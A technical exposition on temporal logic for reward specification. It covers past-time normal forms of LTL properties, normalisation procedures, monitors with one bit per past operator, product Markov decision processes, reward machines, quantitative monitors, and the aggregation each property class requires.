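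G(a → FG b) requires nothing if a never occurs. Once a occurs, b must hold from some step on, and further occurrences of a add nothing. The formula O a → b covers both cases.

The identity for GF a ∧ GF b comes from the proof of the normal-form theorem. Its right-hand side contains b twice and a once. A designer who merges many such conditions one after another should therefore substitute the growing formula for a, which adds a similar length each time, rather than for b, which would double the length each time. For the dual case, FG a ∨ FG b, Manna and Pnueli give FG(b ∨ Y(a S (a ∧ ¬b))). If b fails infinitely often, the formula inside FG requires a to hold from one failure of b to the next, and so permanently from some step on.

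### Requests and answers

Let a be a request and b an answer. G(a → F b) means that every request gets an answer, at the same step or later. The past formula in its normal form, (¬a) B b, is true when no request is pending, that is, when there has been no request since the last answer, or no request at all so far.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
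| Label | ∅ | {a} | ∅ | {b} | {a} | {a} | {b} | {a, b} | ∅ |
| (¬a) B b | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The answer at step 6 settles both the request from step 4 and the one from step 5. If nothing happens after step 8, the value stays at 1 and the trace satisfies the requirement. If a request at step 9 never gets an answer, the value is 0 from step 9 on. If the value keeps returning to 1, no request waits forever, because the value is 1 only when every earlier request has been answered.

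The weak operator B matters on a trace without any requests or answers. Such a trace satisfies G(a → F b), and (¬a) B b is true at every step, but (¬a) S b is always false.

For deliveries and recharges, the construction in the previous section gave GF ¬p, with p = (¬c) S d. This formula agrees with GF((¬d) B c) only because the robot cannot deliver and recharge at the same step. The trace {c, d}, ∅, ∅, … satisfies G(d → F c), and (¬d) B c is true at every step. But p is also true at every step, so GF ¬p is false.

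### How the wording changes the class

The previous section listed Manna and Pnueli's five kinds of response for the robot. All five sound roughly like "deliveries lead to recharges", but six runs in the corridor show how they differ.

| Run | Guarantee: d → F c | Obligation: F d → F(c ∧ O d) | Recurrence: G(d → F c) | Persistence: G(d → FG c) | Reactivity: GF d → GF c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
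| Customer, hall, then the dock for ever | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Customer, hall, dock, hall, and round again for ever | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Customer, hall, dock, hall, customer, then the hall for ever | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| Customer, hall, dock, hall, then the customer for ever | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Hall, customer, then the hall for ever | yes | no | no | no | yes |
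| Customer, then the hall for ever | no | no | no | no | yes |

Dropping the G from the front of G(d → F c) leaves a requirement that applies only to a delivery at step 0. Adding a G before c requires the robot to eventually stay at the dock forever after even one delivery. The reactivity version tolerates finitely many unanswered deliveries, but Manna and Pnueli warn against reading this too literally, since no system can wait to see whether requests will continue forever before deciding to answer them.

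Their fairness conditions for schedulers show the same sensitivity. Weak fairness, the recurrence property GF(¬ready ∨ run), rules out a process that is always ready but never runs from some step on. Strong fairness, the reactivity property GF ready → GF run, rules out a process that is ready infinitely often but runs only finitely often. A process that is ready at every second step and never runs satisfies weak fairness but violates strong fairness.

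The shape of a formula can also suggest too high a class. (a W b) ∧ F b is a conjunction of a safety and a guarantee property, so it looks like an obligation, but it is equivalent to a U b, a guarantee property. Software can settle such cases. Spot is a library for temporal formulas and automata, and Spot's *Algorithms related to the temporal hierarchy* describes a function, mp_class, that returns the most precise class as a letter:

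- S for safety, G for guarantee, and B for properties that are both
- O for obligations that are neither safety nor guarantee properties
- R for recurrence and P for persistence properties that are not obligations
- T for everything else.

To test whether a formula expresses an obligation property, Spot by default converts the formula's automaton into a weak deterministic Büchi automaton, in which the states of each component are either all accepting or all non-accepting. It then checks whether the result is equivalent to the original. Knowing the class before searching for a past formula saves effort, because a property that Spot labels T has no normal form with a single operator in front.

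### Why the identities fail after step 0

The identities are initial equivalences, meaning they are guaranteed to hold only at step 0, so replacing part of a larger formula with its normal form can give a wrong result. On the trace ∅, {a}, {b}, ∅, …, a U b is true at step 1 because a holds at step 1 and b holds at step 2. F(b ∧ Z H a) is false at step 1 because Z H a requires a to hold at every earlier step, and a is false at step 0. Therefore, at step 0, X(a U b) is true but X F(b ∧ Z H a) is false.

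At later steps, the past version of "until" is too strict, because it also requires a at steps before the one in question.

Suppose that after every recharge the robot must stay out of the stairwell (s) until its next delivery: G(c → ((¬s) U d)). Replacing the "until" with its normal form gives

G(c → F(d ∧ Z H ¬s)),

which rejects the acceptable trace {s}, {c}, {d}, ∅, … because of a visit to the stairwell before the recharge. A correct translation starts from the whole requirement. Here a recharge acts as the request and a delivery as the answer, so let n = (¬c) B d, "no delivery is due". The robot may enter the stairwell only while n is true, and n must be true infinitely often. This gives

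GF(n ∧ H(s → n)).

The H records any violation permanently, so one forbidden visit makes the formula inside GF false from then on.

Laroussinie and Schnoebelen propose an operator, N, that makes substitution safe. The formula N f, read "from now on f", is true at a step if f would be true there with all earlier steps forgotten. At every step of every trace, a U b is equivalent to N F(b ∧ Z H a). In their example, any problem after a reset must have had a cause. N requires that cause to come at or after the reset, whereas without N an earlier cause is enough. They show that formulas with N have equivalents without it, though these are often longer.

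### Normalising an arbitrary formula

For formulas that the identities don't cover, *Efficient Normalization of Linear Temporal Logic* gives a procedure that works directly on the formula, without automata. F and U hold only if something happens within finitely many steps, while G and W fail only if something happens within finitely many steps. A formula is in the paper's normal form if its operators, read from the outside in, switch between these two groups at most once. FG(a U b) is not in normal form because it switches twice, from F to G and from G to U.

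The remedy is to distinguish traces by their long-run behaviour. If b occurs only finitely often, a U b is false after the last b, so FG(a U b) is false. If b occurs infinitely often, there is always another b ahead, so a U b and a W b agree at every step. Together these cases give

FG(a U b) = GF b ∧ FG(a W b).

This simplifies further to GF b ∧ FG(a ∨ b), because G(a W b) and G(a ∨ b) are equivalent. The property is neither a recurrence nor a persistence property. A trace of b's alone satisfies it, but no longer does if we insert infinitely many empty labels. A trace that alternates between a and b also satisfies it, but not if we remove the b's. So the property needs two past formulas, b and a ∨ b.

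The procedure lists every formula to the right of a `U` as a candidate for holding infinitely often, and every formula to the left of a `W` as a candidate for always holding from some step on. (`F b` counts as `true U b`, and `G a` as `a W false`.) Each subset of the candidates is a guess about which of them hold in this way on the trace. Given a guess, the procedure can replace operators of one group (`U` or `W`) with operators of the other, or with true or false, and it adds a check that the guess is right. The result is the disjunction of the formulas for all guesses.

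For G(a → F b) there are two candidates, "b infinitely often" and "a → F b from some step on", and hence four guesses. In the version that Weinhuber and colleagues use, two of them reduce to false, and the others simplify to

GF b ∨ ((a → F b) U G ¬a).

Either the answers never stop, or there are no requests from some step on and every request before then gets an answer.

The disjunction can be long. According to *An Efficient Normalisation Procedure for Linear Temporal Logic* (2020), normalising a formula of length n produces at most 2ⁿ disjuncts, with a total length of at most 2^(2n+2) when n exceeds 5. For n = 10, this bound is about four million symbols. Older procedures translate the formula into a counter-free automaton, then into a regular expression, and then back into a formula. Their growth is *non-elementary*, meaning that no tower of exponentials of fixed height bounds the length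 of the result. A newer procedure that uses deterministic automata avoids non-elementary growth and always reaches the lowest possible class, but it is at least doubly exponential because the automata can be that large.

The 2020 procedure takes exponential time even in the best case. G(a → F b) is already in normal form, since it switches only once, from G to F, but the procedure still goes through all four guesses. *A Simple Rewrite System for the Normalization of Linear Temporal Logic* (Esparza, Rubio and Sickert, 2023) replaces the procedure with rewrite rules that can be applied to just the parts of a formula that violate the normal form.

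### From the normalised formula to the past

The normalised formula still contains future operators. Weinhuber and colleagues convert it in linear time into conditions on prefixes, which are written with future formulas. The proof of the normal-form theorem started from these conditions. The result is a formula of LTLf+, a language that Aminof and colleagues introduced, which also has conditions on all prefixes and on some prefix.

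In the example, GF b becomes "infinitely many prefixes end with b", and the other part becomes "all but finitely many prefixes satisfy (a → F b) U G ¬a". For the second kind of part, Weinhuber and colleagues prove the translation correct only for traces that match the guess. This is enough because the same disjunct includes the check for the guess.

The complete translation from LTL has length 2^O(n), and the deterministic automaton built from it is doubly exponential in n, which is the best possible bound for LTL. The translation has exponentially many parts, and each can have a doubly exponential automaton. The total stays doubly exponential because the sizes multiply, and a product of 2^O(n) numbers of size 2^(2^O(n)) is again of size 2^(2^O(n)).

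The paper's results are theorems, and Weinhuber and colleagues leave practical use to future work. They have implemented the translation on top of Spot, with a shortcut that skips normalisation for obligation properties. The evidence that normalisation is practical comes from two other tools, Strix and SemML, which build controllers from LTL formulas. Weinhuber and colleagues report that both tools use normalisation and have dominated the LTL tracks of the annual synthesis competition in recent years.

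Two steps remain before we reach a normal form like those in the table. The formulas inside the prefix conditions have to become past formulas, and the conditions have to merge under one operator. In the example, a prefix satisfies (a → F b) U G ¬a exactly when its last step has no request and no request is pending, so the result so far is

GF b ∨ FG(¬a ∧ ((¬a) B b)).

This is correct, but it uses two operators for a recurrence property whose normal form is GF((¬a) B b). The proof of the normal-form theorem shows how to merge the operators whenever the class allows it.

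The step to past formulas can be expensive. Aminof and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Artale and colleagues that translating future formulas on finite sequences into past formulas takes at least exponential growth in the worst case, and so does the reverse translation. An example with n facts x₁, …, xₙ and one further fact y shows why. Consider the finite sequences in which every step that agrees with the last step on all the x's also agrees with it on y. If "last" is true only at the last step, a future formula for this is

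G(⋀ᵢ (xᵢ ↔ F(xᵢ ∧ last)) → (y ↔ F(y ∧ last))),

where ⋀ᵢ stands for the conjunction over all i from 1 to n. Its length is proportional to n.

Suppose a past formula q of length m expresses the same condition. Then H q means that any two steps that agree on the x's also agree on y. To check this, a deterministic automaton has to store the value of y for each of the 2ⁿ combinations of x's, which takes at least 2^(2ⁿ) states. But a deterministic automaton for a past formula of length m needs at most 2^O(m) states. So m must be at least proportional to 2ⁿ.

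If every step is compared with step 0 instead of the last step, the past formula is the short one:

H(⋀ᵢ (xᵢ ↔ O(xᵢ ∧ ¬Y true)) → (y ↔ O(y ∧ ¬Y true))).

The same argument, with G instead of H, shows that an equivalent future formula must be exponentially long. (The automaton for a future formula of length m has 2^O(m) states only if it may be nondeterministic, but even a nondeterministic automaton needs 2^(2ⁿ) states here.)

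A designer who only wants the reward can skip the translation to a past formula, because a deterministic automaton that evaluates the future formula on each prefix also outputs the required 0s and 1s.

### Writing the past formula directly

A designer can also avoid translation by writing past formulas from the start. Aminof and colleagues define a language for this, PPLTL+, which consists of the formulas G p, F p, GF p and FG p, where p is a past formula, and their Boolean combinations. They write the leading operators as quantifiers over prefixes, but note that G and F would mean the same. PPLTL+ and LTLf+ can both express exactly the properties that LTL can, but they differ in how much computation synthesis and model checking require. *Synthesis* means constructing a system that satisfies the formula whatever its environment does, and *model checking* means verifying that a given system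 satisfies it.

| Language | Synthesis | Model checking |
|---|---|---|
| LTL | 2EXPTIME-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| LTLf+ | 2EXPTIME-complete | EXPSPACE-complete |
| PPLTL+ | EXPTIME-complete | PSPACE-complete |

EXPTIME means exponential time in the length of the formula, 2EXPTIME means doubly exponential time, PSPACE means polynomial memory, and EXPSPACE means exponential memory. A problem is "complete" for a class if it is among the hardest problems in that class. Synthesis has lower complexity for PPLTL+ because a deterministic automaton for a past formula is at most exponentially large, whereas one for a future formula on finite sequences can be doubly exponentially large.

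The table gives complexity in terms of the length of the input, so it leaves out the work of finding the past formula. If every LTL formula had a PPLTL+ equivalent of similar length that was quick to find, we could translate first and solve LTL synthesis in exponential time, which is impossible for a 2EXPTIME-complete problem. Aminof and colleagues conclude that some LTL formulas are exponentially shorter than any equivalent in PPLTL+. For these, PPLTL+ only shifts work to whoever writes the specification, and synthesis from the exponentially longer formula still takes doubly exponential time in the length of the original.

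Aminof and colleagues cite Markey (2003) for other properties whose PPLTL+ formulas really are exponentially shorter than any equivalent LTL formula. The comparison with step 0 is one of these if we put G in front of it, since traces are infinite and the argument about automata still applies. In simple cases, such as those in the table of identities, the two versions have similar lengths, and the past version is longer by a few symbols at most. The lengths are also similar in the planning examples that Aminof and colleagues write in both styles, such as rules for the effects of actions, although they warn that this does not hold for arbitrary formulas.

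So PPLTL+ suits requirements about what has already happened, such as permissions, causes and pending requests. It suits requirements with several nested "untils" less well, because the author has to do by hand what a normalisation procedure would do automatically. The author also has to choose correctly between Y and Z and between S and B.

In practice, the difference between the two finite-trace languages may be smaller than the table suggests. Hausmann, Zhu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Emerson-Lei and Manna-Pnueli Games for LTLf+ and PPLTL+ Synthesis* that the worst-case growth rarely occurs for future formulas on finite sequences, and that the deterministic automaton is often smaller than the nondeterministic one. They built the first synthesis programs for both languages. One program turns safety and guarantee conditions into recurrence conditions before solving the problem, and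 the other handles all four classes directly. The direct method was often faster in their tests.

Designers can also mix past and future operators in one formula and have software convert it. *New Translations From LTL with Past to LDBA and DPA* (2026) translates such formulas into limit-deterministic Büchi automata and deterministic parity automata.

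## The past formula as a Markov reward on a monitor's state

The truth of a past formula can depend on the whole history of a run, but a small machine called a *monitor* can compute it without storing that history. The monitor stores one bit for each past operator in the formula. At every step it reads the current label, computes the formula's truth value and updates its bits.

### One stored bit per operator

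Each past operator has an equivalent definition that looks back only one step. Let a and b be past formulas, and write v(t) for the value of a S b at step t. Then

v(t) = b(t) or (a(t) and v(t − 1)),

because "a since b" is true now if b is true now, or if a is true now and "a since b" was already true one step earlier. The table gives the rules for all the past operators, with k for the bit stored at the previous step.

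| Operator | Value at step t | Bit to store | Bit before step 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y a | k | a(t) | 0 |
| Z a | k | a(t) | 1 |
| a S b | b(t) or (a(t) and k) | the value at step t | 0 |
| a B b | b(t) or (a(t) and k) | the value at step t | 1 |
| O a | a(t) or k | the value at step t | 0 |
| H a | a(t) and k | the value at step t | 1 |

Y and Z follow the same rule and differ only in the initial bit. The same is true of S and B. When operators are nested, the monitor works from the innermost subformula outwards, and it must not overwrite an old bit that it still needs.

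The rules are correct by induction on the step. Suppose that the bits stored at step t − 1 are right. The label at step t gives the values of the single facts, and the connectives combine values that are already known. Y a and Z a take the value that a had one step earlier, which is the stored bit. The formula a S b is true at step t if b(t) is true, or if b was true at an earlier step and a has been true since. The second case means that a(t) is true and a S b was true at step t − 1, which gives the rule in the table. The formula a B b is also true if a has been true at every step so far. In that case, a(t) is true and a B b was true at step t − 1, so the rule stays the same. O a is equivalent to "true S a", and H a to "a B false", so their rules follow.

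At step 0 there is no earlier step, so the stored bits need initial values. An initial bit of 0 makes a S b equal to b(0), and an initial bit of 1 makes a B b equal to "b(0) or a(0)", as their definitions require. The stored bits and the current label therefore determine the formula's truth value at every step.

The running formula p = (¬c) S d has one operator, so its monitor has one bit, m:

m(t) = d(t) or (not c(t) and m(t − 1)), with m(−1) = 0.

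| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | ∅ | {d} | ∅ | {c} | {d} |
| Stored bit m(t − 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| New value m(t) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Not everyone uses the same initial values. *Synthesizing Monitors for Safety Properties*, by Havelund and Roşu, gives "previously a" the current value of a at the first step. Their monitors may start in the middle of a program's run, and they consider the best guess to be that nothing changed just before. This convention can lose a reward. The formula d ∧ ¬Y O d should reward the first delivery, but if the delivery comes at step 0, "previously O d" is already true there, and the robot never receives the reward. The paper's printed recursion for weak since also mistakenly refers back to strong since, so it wrongly makes a B b false at the second step when a is always true and b never is.

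### A monitor with two operators

The stairwell requirement from the previous section, GF(n ∧ H(s → n)), has two past operators. It allows the robot into the stairwell (s) only while no delivery is due, which is what n = (¬c) B d means. With h for the bit of H, the monitor computes

n(t) = d(t) or (not c(t) and n(t − 1)), with n(−1) = 1,

h(t) = (not s(t) or n(t)) and h(t − 1), with h(−1) = 1,

and outputs 1 when both new values are 1. The second equation uses the new value of n, so the order matters. If each label contains at most one fact, this is the full state table, with the next state for each label in the last four columns:

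| State (n, h) | Situation | Output | ∅ | {c} | {d} | {s} |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), start | no delivery due, no violation | 1 | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| (0, 1) | delivery due, no violation | 0 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| (0, 0) | delivery due, past violation | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |
| (1, 0) | no delivery due, past violation | 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |

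The labels ∅, {c}, {d}, {s} give the outputs 1, 0, 1, 1. If the robot instead enters the stairwell before the delivery, the labels ∅, {c}, {s}, {d} give 1, 0, 0, 0, and every later output is 0.

### The product process

A learning agent needs the monitor and the environment in one model. Let e be an environment state, L(e) its label, and m the monitor's state after reading that label. We include the current output in m when the stored bits don't determine it. The states of the *product process* are the pairs (e, m), and its actions are those of the environment. If an action takes the environment from e to e′ with probability p, it takes the product from (e, m) to (e′, m′) with probability p, where m′ is the state the monitor reaches from m by reading L(e′). The product starts in the pair made up of the environment's initial state and the monitor's state after reading that state's label.

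The next pair depends only on the current pair and the action, so the product is a Markov decision process. The reward at (e, m) is the monitor's output in m, which is the truth value of the past formula at that step. This reward is Markov on the product because it depends only on the current pair.

A past formula's signal is generally not a Markov reward on the environment alone, as the first section showed for d ∧ ¬Y p. The same is true of the signal of p, because a robot waiting in the hall should earn 1 if it last visited the customer and 0 if it last visited the dock. In the product these are different states, (hall, 1) and (hall, 0). The only other possible pairs are (dock, 0) and (customer, 1), so the product for p has four states.

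The product also leaves the agent's abilities unchanged. The environment's history determines the monitor's state at every step, so each policy for the environment corresponds to a policy for the product with the same probabilities for all traces and signals.

For discounted and average rewards, the agent doesn't need the history either. Any policy on the product, however much of the history it uses, has a counterpart that depends only on the current pair and the step number. The counterpart chooses each action with the conditional probability that the original policy chooses it, given that pair at that step. By induction, the two policies have the same probability of being in each pair at each step, so they have the same expected reward at each step. In a finite process, standard results then let us drop the step number too. Minimum and limit objectives depend on the whole signal and need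 a separate argument.

A policy that reads only the robot's cell can do much worse. Suppose the reward is d ∧ ¬Y p, which is 1 when the robot makes a delivery and has recharged since the last one. A robot that sees the pair goes left from the hall when the bit is 1 and right when it is 0. It travels back and forth between dock and customer and receives a reward of 1 every four steps, an average of 0.25 per step. A robot that sees only its cell cannot tell which way to go, so its best stationary policy is to toss a coin in the hall. It then reaches the dock or the customer every two steps, and one visit in four is a delivery directly after a recharge, so its average is 0.125.

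### Labels and timing

The proof assumes that the monitor reads every label correctly. How long an error lasts depends on the formula. If the monitor for p misses a recharge, its bit stays wrong until the next delivery or recharge. If the monitor for O d reports a delivery that never happened, its bit stays at 1 permanently. If each step has a 1% chance of a false report, the chance of at least one in 100 steps is about 63%. Latched signals such as this one are therefore the most sensitive to such noise.

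The designer must also decide whether to attach rewards to states or to transitions. For p, the stored bit is the output, so attaching the reward to states is simple. For d ∧ ¬Y p, the monitor stores the current value of p, which is 1 after every delivery, rewarded or not, so the reward cannot be determined from the stored bit alone. The designer can either store the output as an extra bit or compute the reward during the transition, from the old bit and the new label.

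Rewards on transitions leave out step 0, because no transition leads to it. On the run "hall, customer, then the hall for ever", the running formula is false at step 0 and true afterwards, so G p is false. Yet every transition earns 1, so the rewards don't reflect the violation unless the designer adds the reward for step 0 separately.

Rens and Raskin (2020), in *Learning Non-Markovian Reward Models in MDPs*, state that a policy has the same expected value in the product as in the original process, for both discounted sums and long-run averages. However, their printed definition first updates the machine with the new state's label, then computes the reward by applying that label again to the updated machine. With d ∧ ¬Y p, an earlier delivery would always be outstanding on the second reading, so no delivery would earn a reward. Their claim about expected values becomes true if the reward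 is computed from the machine's state before the update.

### How large the monitor can get

A monitor for a formula with n past operators needs at most n bits, so it has at most 2ⁿ states. Storing the output separately at most doubles this number. The product of the environment and the monitor has at most the environment's number of states times the monitor's.

The bound of 2ⁿ is the best possible. *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards* gives the example "a held n steps ago", which is Y Y … Y a with n operators. If two sequences of n labels differ on whether a holds at step i, the monitor must give different outputs for them at step i + n, even when the same labels follow both. It must therefore be in different states after the two sequences. Since there are 2ⁿ possible patterns of a over n steps, the monitor needs at least 2ⁿ states.

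Future formulas on finite sequences can need far more states than past formulas. The previous section's example with n facts needs at least 2^(2ⁿ) states. For n = 5 this is more than four billion, while a past formula with five operators needs at most 32 combinations of bits.

Listing the states is often unnecessary. Aminof and colleagues note that a past formula yields, in linear time, a symbolic automaton, which is a set of update equations instead of a table. A program can run the monitor for "a held 50 steps ago" with 50 bits, although a full table would have about 10¹⁵ rows. A learner that keeps a separate estimate for each state may still have to visit a large number of states.

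*Minimisation* finds the smallest equivalent monitor by merging states that give the same outputs, now and later, whatever labels follow. For the stairwell monitor, we first group the states by output, which puts one state in the output-1 group and three in the output-0 group. Reading {d} takes (0, 1) to the output-1 group but keeps (0, 0) and (1, 0) in the output-0 group, so we put (0, 1) in its own group. Every label takes the other two states to the same group, so we merge them into a single state, "past violation", which reduces the monitor from four states to three.

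The reduction in states can be much larger. To reward a goal within k steps of a command, *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards* uses a formula that checks each of the last k steps for the command, so the monitor has k bits, one for each step. But only the most recent command matters, so the monitor only needs to record how many steps ago it came, or that it is too old to count. For k = 10, this reduces 1,024 combinations to 11.

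Some distinctions between histories matter in general but not in a particular environment. The same paper describes a process in which the reward requires q now and r (p in the paper) two steps ago. If r becomes true while q is false, no action can ever make q true, so the history is irrelevant from then on, but a monitor built from the formula alone still tracks it.

### From checking programs to rewarding behaviour

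The update equations were used to check programs before their use in reinforcement learning. Havelund and Roşu developed their method at NASA's Ames Research Center for the tool PathExplorer. The program under test emits events as it runs, and the monitor reports an error whenever its formula becomes false. Their generator turns a past formula into a short program with two arrays of bits, one for the current values of all subformulas and one for their values a step earlier. For a formula with m + 1 subformulas, the arrays take 2(m + 1) bits however long the tested program runs, and processing each event takes time proportional to the formula's length.

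Roşu's *On Safety Properties and Their Monitoring* reduces the memory to an amount proportional to the number of past operators. It also shows that safety properties in general can be arbitrarily hard to monitor, and that if a property is instead written as a regular expression with a complement operator, the memory can grow faster than any tower of exponentials of fixed height.

Planning researchers developed a similar construction. In 1996, Fahiem Bacchus, Craig Boutilier and Adam Grove proposed specifying history-dependent rewards with past formulas, and gave an algorithm that lists all the states of an equivalent Markov decision process. In *Structured Solution Methods for Non-Markovian Decision Processes* (1997), they replaced the list with additional yes/no variables. In their model, the previous values of all variables must determine the current value of each one. The current value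 of a S b does not meet this condition, because it depends on what is true now. They therefore store Y(a S b) and combine it with the current state to compute the reward. This requires at most one new variable per past operator.

Their example "once, a since (b or yesterday c)" has three operators and needs three variables:

- t₁, the whole formula one step ago
- t₂, the "since" part one step ago
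- t₃, c one step ago.

The formula's current value is then b or t₃ or (a and t₂) or t₁. The reward d ∧ ¬Y p requires only one variable, Y p, although the formula has two operators.

The larger state space need not slow planning down. Bacchus and colleagues use planning methods that represent policies as decision trees and test a variable only where it affects the result. If a robot earns a reward for delivering within five steps of an order, but every attempt is too risky in bad weather, the planner can ignore the time of the order when the weather is bad. They also give a case where this saving may be impossible. The reward requires q now and r exactly n steps ago, and one action makes q true at an unpredictable time within the next n steps. The best policy may need to know exactly when r was true during the last n steps, and possibly no decision tree of less than exponential size represents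 it.

*Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards* compares these translations in a single program and adds another, which builds only the states that the planner reaches. The new translation uses a future-time temporal language with a special symbol for "the reward is due now". The comparison shows that a 1996 translation designed to produce the smallest possible process does not always do so.

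Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi (2017), in *Specifying Non-Markovian Rewards in MDPs Using LDL on Finite Traces (Preliminary Version)*, use a more expressive language based on regular expressions, which can also express counting. They build one automaton for each rewarded formula and combine the automata with the environment. They prove that if each automaton is minimal, the combination is minimal, so a designer can add a new reward without rebuilding the existing automata.

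The result assumes that the product must record which formulas are true. If only the total reward matters, a smaller process may be enough. For example, if a designer assigns 1 to p and 1 to ¬p, the robot receives 1 at every step. Computing that reward requires no memory, but the construction still tracks p.

All these planners give the reward at every step where the formula is true and maximise the expected sum, usually with a discount. This choice of aggregation does not follow from the past formula. With γ = 0.9, "customer, then the hall for ever" receives 10 from the signal of p, and "hall, customer, then the hall for ever" receives 9. Both runs satisfy F p, GF p and FG p, so they should score equally under these three objectives.

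Brafman and colleagues also describe evaluating the formulas only once, on the complete run. They add an action "stop" and a fact "done", and give a reward only when "done" is true. They point out that this changes the best behaviour, because the agent must now make as many formulas as possible true at the same time and gets no credit for those that were true only earlier.

### Reward machines

A monitor outputs a truth value, while a *reward machine* outputs a number directly. Rodrigo Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced reward machines in 2018. Like a monitor, a reward machine has finitely many states and reads labels, but its designer specifies the states and transitions by hand and assigns a reward to each transition. In Rens and Raskin's treasure-hunt example, an agent earns 10 for finding a map, then 25 for hiring a guide, 90 for reaching the treasure and 35 for selling it. In *Do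 It for HER* (2026), Olivieri, Gianola and colleagues describe the automaton of a temporal formula with 0/1 rewards as a simple special case of a reward machine.

The weighted past formulas from the first section can also produce different reward values. For any reward machine without counters, each possible reward has a past formula that is true exactly when the machine gives that reward, so weighting each formula by its reward reproduces the machine's output. A machine with counters can give rewards that these formulas cannot. For example, a two-state machine can reward every second delivery by switching states at each delivery, but no past formula can describe such a counter.

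Reward machines are also useful when nobody has written down the reward rule. In *Online Learning of Non-Markovian Reward Models*, Rens, Raskin and colleagues (2020) let an agent learn the machine from the rewards it receives. A learning algorithm selects a sequence of observations whose rewards it needs, and the agent tries to produce that sequence in the environment. They assume that an uneventful step leaves the machine's state unchanged and always earns the same default reward. This excludes the signal of p if the hall counts as uneventful, since the robot should earn 1 there after a delivery and 0 after a recharge.

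### Graded facts and first-order facts

A 0/1 signal can give a learner very little information. If the reward is O d, every step before the first delivery gets a reward of 0, whether the robot is near the customer or far away. Adalat and Belardinelli address this with *quantitative reward monitors*, in which a fact has a value from 0 to 1. In balancing a pole on a cart, for example, "balanced" is 1 when the pole is upright and falls to 0 as the angle approaches 0.209 radians.

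These monitors replace "and" with the minimum, "or" with the maximum, and "not a" with 1 − a. Registers store numbers where an ordinary monitor stores bits. The register for "eventually a" contains the largest value of a so far, which is a graded version of O a, and the register for "always a" contains the smallest, a graded version of H a. In the same way, the update rule for "since" becomes

v(t) = max(b(t), min(a(t), v(t − 1))).

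A violated safety formula can also block all other rewards for the rest of the run. The monitor's size grows linearly with the length of the formula.

Their definition of the product has a gap, because it pairs the environment's state with the monitor's finite state but leaves out the registers. Suppose d is 1 at the customer and 0.5 in the hall. For "eventually d", a robot in the hall earns 0.5 if it has never left the hall and 1 if it has already visited the customer. The finite state does not depend on the labels, so it does not distinguish these histories. The reward is Markov only if the state includes the registers, which can take many more values than a bit.

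Adalat and Belardinelli compared their monitors with ordinary Boolean ones and with each environment's original, hand-written reward. They used twelve standard environments, with a tabular learning method for small grid worlds and a neural-network method for continuous control. They scored the agents on how much of the task they had completed by the end of an episode, but did not give the agents this score. The table shows some of these scores, averaged over all training episodes.

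| Environment | Hand-written reward | Boolean monitor | Quantitative monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 99.07% | 4.84% | 94.77% |
| Pendulum | 74.39% | 45.03% | 72.11% |
| Mountain Car | 39.82% | 37.04% | 42.28% |
| Frozen Lake | 58.86% | 62.16% | 58.96% |
| Island Navigation | 96.81% | 76.37% | 76.72% |

The quantitative monitor scored higher than the Boolean one in eleven of the twelve environments. The exception, Frozen Lake, contradicts the paper's summary that the quantitative monitor always matches or exceeds the Boolean one. The hand-written reward was the best of the three in nine environments. The quantitative monitor's gains were largest where distance or angle is a good measure of progress. Adalat and Belardinelli note that distance to the goal can mislead in grid worlds because it ignores obstacles. The averages include early episodes, so they reflect the speed of learning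 as well as the quality of the final policy.

*Do It for HER*, from February 2026, keeps the 0/1 signal but makes the facts used in the formula easier to define. In most of the work so far, someone has to write a program that decides from the raw state whether "at the customer" is true. Olivieri and colleagues let the designer write the condition directly into the temporal formula. For a warehouse robot, the condition could be that a package is less than distance r away, has a certain ID, and has a weight below 10. At each step, a general-purpose solver checks which conditions hold, and its answers form the label. The rest of the construction, with an automaton and a product process, stays the same.

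The full logic can also compare a variable's current value with its next one, which makes satisfiability undecidable in general. Olivieri and colleagues exclude such comparisons, so at each step the solver checks a formula without temporal operators over the current values.

Olivieri and colleagues tested the method on a simulated car in a car park and on a robot arm, and dealt with rare rewards in two ways. The first uses the monitor's known transitions. After each real move, the learner calculates what the reward and the next monitor state would have been from every other monitor state, and trains on those cases too. The second, hindsight experience replay, treats the state that a failed run reached as if it had been the goal. Over 20 runs for each parking task, combining the two was the best method or close to it, and they report that in one of the hardest tasks it was the only method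 to learn a successful policy. Plain learning on the product failed completely in the more complex tasks, even though its reward was Markov.

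## Minimum, maximum and the two limits: the aggregation each class requires

A monitor outputs a 0 or a 1 at every step, but to compare policies we need one number for each run. The *aggregation* is the function that turns the full sequence of outputs into that number. Each of the four normal forms has its own aggregation, which gives 1 on traces that satisfy the formula and 0 on all others.

### From the signal to the truth value

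Let r₀, r₁, r₂, … be the signal of a past formula p along a trace, so that rₜ is 1 if p is true at step t and 0 otherwise. The minimum and maximum are the signal's smallest and largest values. Two further aggregations describe its long-run behaviour:

- The *limit superior*, lim sup r, is the limit, as t grows, of the largest value from step t on.
- The *limit inferior*, lim inf r, is the limit, as t grows, of the smallest value from step t on.

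For a signal of 0s and 1s, the limit superior is the largest value that occurs infinitely often, and the limit inferior is the smallest.

| Formula | Holds exactly when |
|---|---|
| G p | min r = 1 |
| F p | max r = 1 |
| GF p | lim sup r = 1 |
| FG p | lim inf r = 1 |

The first two rows follow from the definitions, since the minimum is 1 exactly when no value is 0, and the maximum is 1 exactly when some value is 1. For GF p, the largest value from step t on is 1 if p is true at step t or later, and it can only fall as t grows. Its limit is therefore 1 exactly when it is 1 for every t, which means that p is true infinitely often. For FG p, the smallest value from step t on can only rise as t grows. Its limit is 1 exactly when it reaches 1 at some step, which means that p is true from that step on.

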